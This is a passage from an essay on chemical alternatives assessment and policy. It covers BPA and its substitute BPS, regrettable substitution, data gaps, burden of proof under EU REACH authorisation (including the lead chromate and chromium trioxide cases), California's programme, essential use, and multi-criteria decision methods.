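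The EPA's ratings omit endocrine activity, which could easily mislead a buyer. Under GreenScreen's rules, those ratings alone would put BPA in Benchmark 1, because of its high rating for development, and BPS in Benchmark 2. A high rating for endocrine activity would put BPS in Benchmark 1 as well. GreenScreen includes that endpoint, so its assessors would have had to rate it or at least record a gap.

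### The move to bisphenol S

Paper makers had begun replacing BPA in thermal paper before anyone had settled the matter. BPS became the most common replacement, according to *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?*, and some of the paper was labeled "BPA-free".

In *Bisphenol S and F*, Rochester and Bolden (2015) reviewed research on the hormonal effects of BPS and bisphenol F (BPF), another common substitute. Their search found 1,370 studies, of which 32 were relevant. Seven used live animals, and 25 used only cells or other laboratory preparations. In rats, both substitutes made the uterus grow, a standard sign of oestrogen-like activity. Zebrafish that lived in water containing BPS laid fewer eggs, and the eggs took longer to hatch.

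Rochester and Bolden could compare oestrogenic potency directly because seventeen studies had tested BPA in the same experiments as one or both of its substitutes, BPF and BPS. With BPA's potency set at 1, BPF averaged 1.07 (range 0.10 to 4.83) and BPS averaged 0.32 (range 0.01 to 0.90). The reviewers concluded that both substitutes were "as hormonally active as BPA".

That conclusion fits BPF better than BPS, which was about a third as potent as BPA on average and weaker in every one of these tests. But in two other studies, which tested a different way oestrogen acts, through receptors on the cell's membrane, BPS was at least as potent as oestradiol, the body's main oestrogen. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the cell studies, and potency in cell tests doesn't show how much harm a receipt does. The review is still good evidence against assuming that BPS is hormonally inactive,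 which a shopper might reasonably take "BPA-free" to mean.

Exposure was also substantial. Rochester and Bolden cite urine tests of 100 American adults with no special exposure at work, which found BPA in 95 per cent, BPS in 78 per cent and BPF in 55 per cent. The highest concentration of BPS was about a third of the highest for BPA, but the highest for BPF was more than five times BPA's. Another American study, cited in *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?*, found BPA in 96 per cent of samples, BPS in 89 per cent and BPF in 67 per cent.

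Later reviews disagree about how harmful BPS is. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects* concluded that BPS in the diet is probably more toxic to the reproductive system than BPA, but seems less likely to damage DNA or promote one type of breast cancer. It called for the same legal restrictions on both. *Replacement bisphenols, phthalates, and micro-/nanoplastic exposures in human reproductive endocrinology* was more cautious, rejecting both the assumption that all the substitutes are safer than BPA and the claim that all of them are more hazardous. In samples of adult human testis, different bisphenols changed hormone secretion by different amounts and in different directions.

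European regulators have moved closer to treating the two chemicals alike. In 2022 the European Union classified BPS as a presumed human reproductive toxicant, a more serious rating than the EPA's "moderate". In December 2024 the European Commission adopted Regulation 2024/3190, which bans BPA from materials that touch food, with some exceptions and transition periods. The ban also covers other "hazardous" bisphenols unless the Commission authorises a particular use. These are bisphenols that EU law already classifies as known or presumed causes of cancer, genetic damage, reproductive harm or endocrine disruption, so they include BPS. The regulation does not apply to receipts.

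### Why the substitute looks safer

Replacing a harmful option with one that proves as harmful or worse is called regrettable substitution. Rochester and Bolden give pesticides, flame retardants and perfluorinated chemicals as examples. Ranking options by their known hazards tends to produce such substitutions, because less-studied options have fewer known hazards and so appear safer.

Suppose that an old chemical is harmful on 5 endpoints and researchers have tested all of them. A substitute is harmful on 10, but researchers have tested only a fifth of its endpoints. On average they will have found 2 of the 10 hazards, so the substitute is twice as harmful as the old chemical and looks less than half as harmful. More generally, if a chemical has h hazards and researchers have tested a share q of its endpoints, they can expect to know of q × h hazards. The substitute looks better than the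 old chemical whenever

q₁ × h₁ < q₀ × h₀,

where 1 stands for the substitute and 0 for the old chemical. The formula assumes that the tests never miss a hazard and that researchers choose the endpoints at random. In practice they choose the ones they suspect, but this doesn't remove the bias, because they usually suspect the old chemical first.

The difference in q is rarely due to chance. Regulators restrict a chemical because research has shown that it may be harmful, so it has usually been studied more than its replacement. A firm that then picks the candidate with the fewest known hazards will tend to pick the one that scientists have studied least. Checking only lists of restricted chemicals has much the same effect, since an unstudied chemical is unlikely to be listed.

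Some hazard ratings have this bias built in. GreenScreen's criteria for cancer follow an international classification system in which a known or presumed carcinogen rates high and a suspected one rates moderate. The National Research Council explains that these classes reflect the strength of the evidence, not the level of cancer risk in people. A chemical can therefore move from moderate to high just because someone completes another study. The same criteria do protect against the crudest mistake, treating an unstudied chemical as safe, because a chemical rates low only if adequate studies have found no evidence that it causes cancer.

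The most convenient substitute for a hazardous chemical is often a close relative with similar hazards, such as BPS for BPA. Research on the substitute tends to begin once it is in wide use, and to focus on the hazards suspected of the original. *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates* reports that scientists still know much less about the substitutes than about BPA, and that studies have concentrated on endocrine activity. Other hazards of BPS could therefore remain unknown even after years of research.

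A chemical chosen at random from the unstudied majority may well be safer than a well-studied one such as BPA, because researchers choose chemicals to study partly because they look dangerous. But manufacturers don't choose substitutes at random, and a close relative of BPA deserves more suspicion than an unrelated chemical.

### An example with gaps

In the following invented comparison, A is the chemical now in use, and B and C are possible substitutes. Scores run from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful), and a question mark means that data are missing.

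| Endpoint | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 2 | 1 | ? |
| Harm to development | 3 | ? | ? |
| Endocrine activity | 3 | ? | ? |
| Aquatic toxicity | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Persistence | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total of known scores | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Adding the scores treats a point for persistence as equal to a point for cancer. Few people would accept that, but adding makes it easy to see how the gaps in the data affect the result. The assessor can fill each gap with 0, the middle of the scale or the maximum.

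| Score for each gap | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (0) | 10 | 4 | 3 | C, B, A |
| Average (2) | 10 | 8 | 9 | B, C, A |
| Worst case (4) | 10 | 12 | 15 | A, B, C |

The same evidence leads to different choices depending on how the firm treats missing data. If it counts gaps as harmless, it chooses C, the option people know least about, whereas if it assumes the worst, it keeps A, even though B might be much safer.

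If every gap has the score g, the totals are 10 for A, 4 + 2g for B and 3 + 3g for C. C has the lowest total when g is below 1, B when it is between 1 and 3, and A when it is above 3. The assessor therefore needs to judge only whether the missing hazards are likely to be slight, middling or severe, and someone who disagrees with the choice can say which of these judgements they dispute.

The assessor can also report a range instead of a total: 10 for A, 4 to 12 for B, and 3 to 15 for C. A's score falls within both of the other ranges, so the known scores alone don't establish that either substitute is safer than A. GreenScreen's worst-case score similarly shows how bad a chemical could still turn out to be.

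### What it costs to fill the gaps

A decision-maker can require a minimum set of data before calling any alternative safer. The OECD's *Guidance on Key Considerations* (2021) is meant to help governments and firms agree on the minimum requirements. Washington State includes data requirements in its criteria for safer chemicals.

Such a rule would exclude C from the example if it required data on three of the five endpoints. If it required all five, it would also exclude B, leaving the firm with the chemical it wanted to replace. New chemicals usually have the largest data gaps, so a strict data requirement favors older ones. For this reason, the National Research Council warns assessors against rejecting a promising alternative early because of gaps that someone could fill later.

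Filling data gaps takes money and time, and people meanwhile remain exposed to the old chemical. One endpoint can require several tests. To give a low rating for endocrine activity, GreenScreen assessors need negative results on at least five hormonal pathways, which cover imitating or blocking oestrogens, imitating or blocking male hormones, and affecting the thyroid. The EPA suggested giving priority to chemicals that manufacturers use, or are likely to use, in large volumes. It also makes sense to start with tests that could change the decision. For example, if the other gaps count as 2, a test that gave B a 4 for endocrine activity would raise its total from 8 to 10, and C would become the best choice.

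Assessors can fill gaps more cheaply by inferring a chemical's hazards from those of similar chemicals. If B has nearly the same structure as A, the assessor might give it A's scores of 3 for development and for endocrine activity. B's total then becomes 10, the same as A's, so switching from A to B would not lower the total. If C is unrelated and its gaps still count as 2, it becomes the best choice with a total of 9.

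The EPA relied heavily on such inferences in its receipts assessment. It rated seven of the 19 substitutes high for developmental harm, inferring each rating from experiments on a similar chemical. Without those inferences, the seven would have had no rating for developmental harm and could have looked safer than BPA on the endpoint where BPA rated worst.

But similar chemicals don't always behave alike. Even in tests of a single kind of activity, the potency of BPS relative to BPA varied ninetyfold across experiments, and the bisphenols in the testis samples sometimes had opposite effects. Assessors who infer a chemical's harms from data on similar chemicals can therefore reject a harmless chemical or approve a harmful one.

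The 2026 edition of the GreenScreen guidance uses predictions of this kind but gives them limited weight. For each endpoint without measurements, assessors must make a good-faith effort to examine at least one similar chemical. They must also use computer models that estimate, from a molecule's structure, how long it will persist, how toxic it will be to aquatic life and whether it may cause cancer. Clean Production Action generally treats these estimates as low-confidence evidence. A structural alert, which is a molecular feature associated with harm, can support a moderate or higher hazard rating, but the lack of an alert is not enough for a low one. These rules make it harder for an untested chemical to be rated safe because of a prediction, but some harmless chemicals will keep a poor rating until somebody pays for tests.

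Regulators can also avoid much of the testing by restricting a whole class of related chemicals. The National Research Council gives an example with two flame retardants. If an assessor names only pentabromodiphenyl ether as the chemical of concern, its close relative decabromodiphenyl ether can appear on the list of alternatives. Naming all polybrominated diphenyl ethers rules it out. A class restriction stops manufacturers from replacing one member of the class with another, and regulators no longer have to prove harm separately for each chemical.

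A class rule may restrict some chemicals that are safe and useful. Washington State allows for them with separate criteria for alternatives within a class. A class rule can also push users towards chemicals that people know even less about. In the example, a ban on the family that includes A and B would leave only C, which has three of its five endpoints unknown.

The effect of banning a class of chemicals depends heavily on how the regulator defines the class. The European regulation on food materials relies on existing classifications, so it leaves out any bisphenol that turns out to be harmless, but also any that nobody has studied enough to classify. A manufacturer could replace BPS with an understudied bisphenol without breaching this ban, although other food-safety rules might still prevent it.

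## Deciding what is feasible, and who must show it

A firm may accept that another option is safer but argue that it isn't feasible because it doesn't work well enough, costs too much or is too hard to obtain. The workshop's substitute solvent, for example, might clean metal well at a fair price but be unavailable because only one small factory makes it and has already sold its output.

Each of these tests depends on a choice. If "well enough" means as well as the present product in every respect, almost no alternative will pass. Economic feasibility depends on whose finances are considered, since a cost that would close one workshop may be trivial for the trade as a whole. Availability depends on when it is assessed, because suppliers often expand only after a restriction has created demand.

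The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that officials study the evidence and judge that there is a probability p that a feasible, safer alternative exists. Suppose too that a party proves its claim only by making it at least s likely. If the regulator has to prove that an alternative exists, it can restrict the product only when

p ≥ s.

If the firm has to prove that no alternative exists, it can keep using the product only when

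p ≤ 1 − s.

If s is 0.9, the regulator loses whenever p is below 0.9, and the firm loses whenever p is above 0.1. When p is between 0.1 and 0.9, the same evidence keeps the product in use under one rule and removes it under the other. A stricter standard of proof widens that range.

The burden of proof also affects what evidence officials see. A firm knows its own process better than anyone and will describe it in detail if its permission depends on doing so, but it has an incentive to conclude that the alternatives are inadequate. Firms that sell the alternatives have the opposite incentive, so officials learn more when they hear from both.

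### Authorisation under REACH

The European Union's main chemicals law, the REACH regulation of 2006, places this burden on firms. First, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) identifies a "substance of very high concern", such as one that causes cancer or harms reproduction. The European Commission may then add it to a list of substances that need authorisation and set a "sunset date", after which nobody may sell or use the substance without permission. A firm that applies at least 18 months before that date may continue to sell or use the substance until the Commission decides.

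Every applicant must analyse the alternatives, including their risks and technical and economic feasibility. If the applicant shows that it adequately controls the risk, the Commission must grant permission. Otherwise the applicant must show that the benefits of the use outweigh the risk and that there is no suitable alternative, which officials call the socio-economic route. The second condition comes close to O'Brien's rule that no risk is acceptable if there are better alternatives, because even very large benefits cannot make up for failing to meet it.

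Two ECHA committees, one for risk and one for socio-economic analysis, give opinions after a public consultation. The Commission then drafts a decision, and a committee of member states votes on it. Permissions last for a limited period, after which the holder must justify the use again. In early 2026, for example, the medical company Baxter received permission to use the plasticiser DEHP until December 2028 for some purposes and until December 2031 for others, according to the European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026).

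An alternative may suit most of the market but not the applicant. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) defines a suitable alternative as one that is safer, feasible in the EU outside the laboratory, and obtainable in sufficient quantity. If one exists but the applicant can show that neither the firm nor its customers could feasibly adopt it, the Commission may still grant permission, provided that the benefits outweigh the risk and the applicant submits a substitution plan, which commits the firm to a timetable of steps towards the alternative.

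In *Authorisation and Restrictions*, an ECHA presentation, Doyle (2025) counted 585 uses in firms' applications for permission and requests to renew it. Of these uses, 55 per cent involved compounds of hexavalent chromium, or chromium(VI), which can cause cancer.

Refusals are rare. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the two committees had given positive opinions on almost all the applications processed so far. To show that it was willing to refuse, it cited seven recent cases in which it had proposed refusal. In two of these, the applicant withdrew before a decision, according to the Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* of June 2025. The seven cases are examples rather than a full count, and one application can cover several uses, so dividing seven by 585 would not give a refusal rate.

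A low refusal rate would not prove that the Commission is lenient, because firms that can easily switch have no reason to apply. By Doyle's count, 27 of the 59 substances on the list had attracted no applications. Some may have had few users to begin with, but firms may have stopped using the others because they would have had to prove a need.

### The lead chromate pigments

In November 2013, DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling a yellow and a red pigment containing lead and chromium. The pigments are bright and durable, and firms used them on steel bridges, cranes, warning signs and roads. The EU had put them on the authorisation list because they can cause cancer and harm reproduction. ECHA's risk committee could find no safe level of exposure, so the company had to take the socio-economic route and show that there was no suitable alternative for any of six uses.

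Sérafin recounts in *Une interprétation stricte des conditions nécessaires à l'octroi d'une autorisation* that DCC compared the pigments with other substances and concluded that none had equivalent technical properties. But one participant in the public consultation said that, under certain conditions, alternatives were on sale in the EU for all six uses. Two member states and Norway reported that nobody used the pigments in yellow road paint on their territory, and one of the member states had banned that use 20 years earlier. The socio-economic committee also acknowledged some uncertainty. The Commission responded mainly by asking DCC for more information.

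In September 2016, the Commission authorised all six uses, with 23 member states in favour, three against and two abstaining. Customers could use the pigments only where nothing else achieved the performance they needed, and they had to send ECHA detailed proof of that need by June 2017.

Sweden sued, and in March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the decision in *Sweden v Commission* (T-837/16). The court held that an applicant who leaves real doubt about whether alternatives are available has not met the burden of proof, and that the Commission must then refuse the application. In a letter to the member states' committee, the campaign network EEB (2019) pointed out that, under the ruling, nobody else in the procedure has to prove that an alternative exists, and a competitor or government only has to raise a well-founded doubt.

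The Commission appealed, arguing that this standard was impossible to meet because every scientific assessment leaves some uncertainty. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). Applicants do not have to prove with absolute certainty that no alternatives exist, and the Commission may accept negligible doubts once it has examined enough reliable information. In terms of the rule above, s is high but less than 1. The court also held that the condition in the permission was not a true restriction, since it only repeated what the law already required. By asking customers to prove their need afterwards, the Commission had shown that it did not know whether alternatives existed when it granted the permission.

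The Commission's other defence matters more for judging feasibility in general. The Commission conceded that alternatives were on the market but said they did not perform as well as the pigments. It had applied a "threshold of zero" for loss of performance, so any drop in quality disqualified an alternative. The Court of Justice said such a threshold would be unlawful, because REACH exists to get dangerous substances replaced and allowing no loss of performance would often prevent that. The court did not say how much loss is acceptable, so a regulator still has to decide, for example, whether a road marking that fades a year sooner is good enough.

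The ruling also changed what firms can gain from developing substitutes. If a competitor can keep selling the old product because it performs slightly better, a firm that invested in a safer one may never recover its costs. An official quoted in the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) said it should pay to lead in replacing hazardous substances.

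The annulment left DCC free to sell the pigments, although the General Court had thought it would stop the sales. DCC had applied on time, so it could keep selling while it waited for a valid decision. It would also have escaped the annulled permission's limits of 2,100 tonnes a year for the yellow pigment and 900 for the red. In 2021 the Court of Justice therefore kept the effects of the unlawful decision in force until the Commission made a new one. The Commission refused permission in 2022, more than eight years after the application and almost seven years after the sunset date.

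### Chromium trioxide and the value of delay

The European Parliament won a similar case over chromium trioxide, which platers use to give metal and plastic a hard or shiny surface. In April 2023, the Court of Justice annulled most of a permission that covered many firms through a joint application (*Parliament v Commission*, C-144/21). The University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023) lists the two grounds, an insufficient risk assessment and deficient information about alternatives.

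According to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), applicants now have to justify both the function they need and the level of performance. They must describe their products precisely enough for a meaningful comparison, so phrases such as "various items" are too vague. An applicant who says that customers would reject an alternative must provide solid evidence and show that it tried to explain to them the reasons for the change. These requirements address a common weakness in feasibility claims, which is that a firm can present a customer's preference as a technical need. The Commission checked its pending applications against the ruling and found 12 incomplete, mostly because they had not justified the function or the performance.

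The court left the annulled permission in effect for a year. The Commission had not made a new decision by April 2024, so the firms were again waiting for an answer and could use chromium trioxide without the permission's conditions.

A burden of proof has little force if a party that fails to meet it can carry on anyway. The Commission has three months to draft a decision after receiving the committees' opinions, but it has taken 14.5 months on average. Some cases took up to 54 months from the opinions to the final decision. In her October 2024 *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, the European Ombudsman said some applicants might be submitting incomplete applications to gain time, and urged the Commission to dismiss such applications promptly. She did not establish that any firm had done this. But an applicant that expects to lose has an incentive to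 do so, because a slow rejection can give it several more years of sales.

Two applications for DEHP show how long the wait for a decision can be. EEB reported in its 2019 letter that the manufacturers Grupa Azoty and Deza had announced they were giving up phthalate plasticisers or moving to safer ones, though both still had applications pending. Grupa Azoty withdrew its application in 2020 and Deza in 2023.

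The Commission denied being lenient and blamed the delays on an unexpectedly large number of applications, disagreements among member states and the need to apply new case law. It also concluded that authorisation is too burdensome for widely used substances. In April 2025, at the Commission's request, ECHA proposed replacing authorisation for chromium(VI) with a restriction. Under the plan Doyle described, the EU would ban these compounds except in six categories of use, where firms would have to keep emissions and workers' exposure below fixed limits. ECHA included barium chromate, which had never needed authorisation, because firms might otherwise adopt it as a regrettable substitute. ECHA's committees were due to give their opinions by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the Commission has extended many existing chromium permissions to July 2030, according to CDX, a vendor that tracks chemicals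 rules.

A restriction would be much quicker to run, and its limits would apply to every user at once. But a plater in one of the six categories would no longer have to show that it had no alternative, only that it met the limits. Regulators would go back to asking whether the risk is low enough instead of whether the harm is necessary.

The Commission has also pointed to a wider revision of REACH, which it first promised in its 2020 chemicals strategy and still described as forthcoming in January 2025. The Ombudsman replied that the effects of both measures were too uncertain to answer the concern about delays, and that the three-month limit applies until legislators change it.

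### California's two-stage analysis

California's Safer Consumer Products programme, which began in October 2013, also makes manufacturers analyse alternatives, but only after the state has singled out a chemical in a particular product. In the first stage, the manufacturer describes what the product has to do, asks whether the chemical is necessary, and screens possible replacements. In the second, it compares the remaining options in depth, including their performance, cost and life-cycle effects. The manufacturer may decide to keep the chemical, but the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control can then require warnings, further research or safer disposal, or restrict or ban the product.

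Unlike REACH, the programme allows a use without requiring the firm to prove its case first. The department must adopt a separate regulation for each product before any manufacturer has to submit an analysis. In the first ten years it listed fewer than ten kinds of product, including children's foam sleeping mats containing certain flame retardants and paint strippers made with methylene chloride. The first-stage questions are good, but the state has put them to very few manufacturers.

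California's hardest case so far is 6PPD, a chemical that stops tyres from cracking by reacting with ozone before the ozone can attack the rubber. The reaction produces 6PPD-quinone, which rain washes off roads into streams. Tian and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2021 that this by-product was killing coho salmon near Seattle. California listed tyres containing 6PPD in October 2023. In a joint first-stage analysis submitted the following year, a consortium of tyre makers found no replacement ready to use. That may well be correct, since a tyre that cracks can kill people and a new additive needs long testing both in rubber and on fish.

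Working together saves the tyre makers from repeating the same tests. It also leaves fewer competitors with a reason to dispute the findings. In the pigments case, outsiders who knew the market cast doubt on the applicant's analysis, but when a whole industry writes the analysis, the most likely critics are independent scientists and suppliers of rival additives.

### Essential use

Assessors using any of these procedures accept the function the firm is asking about and look for another way to perform it. On 20 February 2026 the European Commission (2026) partially granted a Romanian company's application to use chromium trioxide, a carcinogen, in plating plastic parts for coffee machines and bathroom fittings. One purpose was a durable decorative surface. Whether another process can produce the same finish is a question about feasibility, separate from whether the finish is worth using a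 carcinogen for.

The concept of essential use puts that second question into law. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, defined the concept in 1992. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if there is no feasible alternative acceptable for health and the environment. Asthma inhalers qualified for a time because patients needed them and manufacturers had not yet developed other propellants.

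Ian Cousins and colleagues applied the definition to PFAS, a large family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals, in *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out* (2019). They sorted uses into three groups:

| Group | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential | Convenient, but not needed for health, safety or the functioning of society | Dental floss, ski wax |
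| Substitutable | An important function that something else can now perform adequately | Most firefighting foams, some waterproof clothing |
| Essential | An important function with no established alternative | Some medical devices and protective clothing |

Regulators can end the uses in the first group without searching for alternatives, which is the most contested part of the work. Cousins and colleagues also stressed that a use can leave the third group if someone develops an alternative.

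In April 2024 the European Commission adopted criteria for essential use that keep the Montreal Protocol's two-part test and apply it to the most harmful chemicals. An alternative is acceptable if it is safer and performs well enough for society's purposes, even if it does not perform as well as the original. The criteria guide officials and legislators when they write or revise laws, but do not change any law by themselves.

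Deciding what society needs is difficult. Few people would defend PFAS in ski wax, but the Montreal Protocol's wording includes cultural and intellectual life, so a restorer who needs a particular pigment for an old painting could make a reasonable case. The answer also depends on how the use is described. An ambulance is essential, but a stain-resistant coating on its seats may not be, so an assessor should ask what the chemical contributes rather than how important the product is. Even then, the test gives officials more power over what people may buy than a comparison of solvents does. The test is easier to justify when the harm is severe and falls on people who get nothing from the product.

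### Is feasibility the right limit?

Some laws use feasibility to set how strict the whole rule is. The United States' Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In 2006, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit for chromium(VI) in workplace air under the Act from 52 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre. It estimated that a working lifetime at the new limit would still cause 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. It did not set a lower limit because it judged that some trades could not comply with one.

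Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner attacked this way of setting limits in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010). They argued that a regulator who asks only what an industry can bear will regulate some industries too much and others too little, because the answer doesn't depend on how much good the rule would do. Suppose that a rule would cost each of two industries 50 million dollars a year:

| | Annual profit | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented | Feasible? |
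|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A | $1,000 million | 1 | $50 million | Yes |
| Industry B | $40 million | 100 | $0.5 million | No |

If neither industry can pass the cost on to its customers, a regulator using a feasibility test would impose the rule on A and spare B, although the rule would do a hundred times as much good in B for the same money. Masur and Posner preferred cost-benefit analysis, which would support the rule in B but probably not in A. They saw no good reason to treat factory closures as a special kind of harm, since a regulator can count laid-off workers' losses along with the other costs.

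David Driesen defended feasibility in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005) and answered Masur and Posner in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011). Under the principle, as he describes it, regulators should reduce serious harms as far as they can without causing widespread closures. He justifies this by how the burdens are distributed. If a rule makes a product slightly more expensive, millions of customers each lose a little, whereas a worker who gets cancer or a town whose factory closes loses a great deal, and adding up the losses hides this difference. He also saw an advantage in the information required, since regulators need to know what control technology can do and what it costs, but don't have to put a monetary value on every death and illness. This advantage is considerable when many of the hazard data are missing, as they were for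 the substitutes for BPA.

Driesen's argument is more persuasive for industry A than for industry B. A's customers or owners can absorb the cost, and the person whose life the rule saves would otherwise have borne the whole harm. In B, the test protects jobs but allows a hundred deaths a year, and those deaths are concentrated losses too. Industry B's best argument is that society would lose whatever it makes, and how strong that is depends on the alternatives. If other firms already provide the same service more safely, closing B would eliminate jobs and capital, but the need would still be met. REACH's substitution plan gives a firm like B a limited time to switch if it cannot afford to do so today. The lead pigments case suggests that the time limit must be firm.

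## Choosing between options that are better in different ways

An assessor may still have several options left after dropping the infeasible ones. The choice is easy if one option dominates the rest, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose the workshop owner hears of another solvent that would leave a risk of 2 at a cost of 7. The substitute already on the list leaves a risk of 1 at a cost of 6, so it dominates the other solvent, and the owner can reject that solvent without deciding how much safety is worth.

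None of the owner's remaining options dominates another. Carrying on is cheaper than ventilation but riskier, and ventilation is cheaper than the substitute but riskier. Dominance becomes rarer as more criteria are added. If two options are equally likely to be better on each of five criteria, and the results are independent, the chance that one of them is better on all five is only 1 in 16. BPA and BPS are one pair in which neither option dominates the other.

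*Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* (Jacobs, Malloy and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 published methods and found that almost half did not cover how to weigh the trade-offs and pick an option. Nine did not discuss whether some criteria matter more than others. People who use such a method have to balance the evidence in their heads, and there may be more of it than one person can keep in mind. *Advancing Alternative Analysis* (Malloy, Zaunbrecher and colleagues, 2017) warned that balancing evidence this way can produce different decisions in similar cases and reasoning that outsiders can't follow.

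### Screening out the worst hazards

An assessor can apply the criteria one at a time instead of weighing them all at once. The first step might drop every option with a serious health hazard, the next might drop those that perform badly, and the last might pick the cheapest of what remains. With this procedure, the assessor rejects a carcinogen before considering its price, so a low price can't make up for the hazard.

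Jacobs and colleagues describe the order of the steps as an implicit weighting, since the first criterion has the most influence. That is true if each step keeps only the best few options, or if the assessor stops at the first acceptable one. But if every step has a fixed pass mark and the assessor applies them all, the order does not affect the result, because an option has to pass every test. A criterion's influence then depends on how strict its pass mark is.

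*Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* (London, Glüge and Scheringer, 2024) describes a scoring method with a pass mark. The method converts each hazard rating into a number: 1 for low, 0.6 for moderate, 0.25 for high and 0.1 for very high. Because some hazards, such as persistence and bioaccumulation, matter mainly in combination, the method averages the numbers within each such group and scales some of the results down. A chemical's final score is its lowest group score, and a chemical that scores below 0.17 counts as a regrettable substitute.

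If a chemical is very highly toxic to people but has low hazard ratings for persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity to wildlife, its ordinary average is 0.775, which seems acceptable. Under London and colleagues' method it scores 0.07 and fails. They criticised earlier studies for averaging equally weighted hazards by default, because this lets good ratings conceal a hazard that European law treats as disqualifying.

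Someone still has to decide which hazards can disqualify a chemical by themselves. In the standard version of the method, a chemical that is very persistent but otherwise harmless scores 0.47 and passes. If persistence counts as a group of its own, as some scientists think it should, the same chemical fails.

A strict screen can also reject every option. London and colleagues tested the method on the flame retardant decaBDE and 16 possible replacements, and all 17 failed, with scores between 0.07 and 0.10. A manufacturer could still rank them, but the differences are small, so it would probably do better to return to the statement of function and look for a material that doesn't need a flame retardant.

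### Weighted scoring

With weighted scoring, the assessor considers all the criteria together. The general name for methods of this kind is multi-criteria decision analysis. In the simplest version, the assessor gives each option a score between 0 and 1 on every criterion, gives each criterion a weight, and adds up the results:

total = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … ,

where v is the score on a criterion, w is that criterion's weight, and the weights sum to 1. A good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another, which specialists call compensation.

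In the workshop's case, the assessor gives the highest risk on the list (9) a safety score of 0 and the lowest (1) a score of 1, and scores the others in proportion. The assessor scores cost the same way. Suppose the owner says safety matters twice as much as cost, so safety gets a weight of 2/3 and cost 1/3.

| Option | Safety score | Cost score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
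| Ventilation | 0.625 | 0.833 | 0.694 |
| Substitute solvent | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |

Ventilation wins narrowly. It would win with any weight on safety between about 0.21 and 0.69. The owner would change nothing if the weight were lower and would switch solvents if it were higher.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the assessor puts the other solvent back on the list. It costs 7, so the cost scale now runs from 0 to 7 instead of 0 to 6. The other solvent scores only 0.583, but the new scale raises ventilation's total to 0.702 and the substitute's to 0.714, so the substitute now ranks first. When the owner said that safety matters "twice as much", the owner didn't specify how much safety was being compared with how much money.

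An assessor can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before seeing the options. London and colleagues took these limits from European regulations where they could. For example, a chemical's persistence rates high if its half-life in fresh water is more than 40 days, and very high if it is more than 60, regardless of the other chemicals being compared. They also required that a regulator's verdict on one chemical not depend on which others are in the analysis, so they ruled out several well-known techniques, including two outranking methods, which compare options in pairs and build a ranking from the results.

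Malloy, Sinsheimer and colleagues (2013), in *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis in regulatory alternatives analysis*, compared lead bar solder with its lead-free replacements using both outranking and a form of weighted scoring, with software they had developed for regulators. Their main criteria included technical feasibility, economic feasibility and effects on human health. They asked stakeholders how much each criterion mattered and derived the weights from the answers. Because the weights and the hazard data were both open to dispute, they varied the weights, the conventions for handling data, and the order of the decision to see how this affected the ranking.

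They ranked all the solders and could show how much each main criterion contributed to the ranking. That breakdown is more useful than the ranking alone. If a lead-free solder comes first because of its health score, a manufacturer who doubts its reliability can check whether a lower technical score would move it down. According to Jacobs and colleagues, Malloy's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) also used two case studies to show that the choice between screening and weighing all the criteria together can change the outcome. A regulator who lets firms pick their own method therefore gives them some control over the outcome.

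### A trial with marine paint

Christian Beaudrie and colleagues tested whether formal methods help the people who would have to use them, and published the results in a 2021 paper. UCLA Anderson Review's *Should Manufacturers Use Formal Procedures to Evaluate Alternative Materials?* describes the trial, a two-day workshop in 2017 about paint that keeps barnacles off boat hulls. When countries banned the highly toxic tributyltin from such paint in the late 1980s, manufacturers turned to copper, which regulators are now trying to phase out because it harms marine life. At the workshop, twelve experts from government, industry and non-governmental organisations played a paint manufacturer looking for an alternative to copper. They worked through three sets of options, each with a different method.

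- Before the workshop, each expert chose from the first set without any formal aid. Eight of the 12 picked the same option, and a ninth ranked it second. It did well on performance and cost but raised concerns about toxicity.
- On the first day, they used weighted-scoring software on the second set. Half the design was individual: members of one group set their own scores and weights, and they agreed on the top option. The other group worked together, then rejected the software's winner and chose something else. Its members disliked how the software combined their different weights and let good scores make up for bad ones.
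- On the last day, all 12 compared the third set in pairs. They discarded weak options and ignored criteria on which the options hardly differed, then scored what was left and voted.

The experts said the formal methods helped them understand the trade-offs much better and made it easier to explain a decision. They were about equally satisfied with every method except the software when used in a group. Even so, they expected their organisations to keep choosing without formal aids, because the tools take time and money.

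The trial can't show which method leads to better choices. The options changed along with the method, so a different choice on the second day might be due to the paints. There was no correct answer to compare the choices with, and 12 people is a small sample. Beaudrie and colleagues did not call any method the best. The most informative result may be the group that overruled its software. Its members had accepted the criteria and supplied the weights, but they realized they objected to compensation only when they saw the winner. A firm could discover such an objection sooner by asking at the start whether any hazard is so bad that nothing could make up for it.

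### Hansson's dying lake

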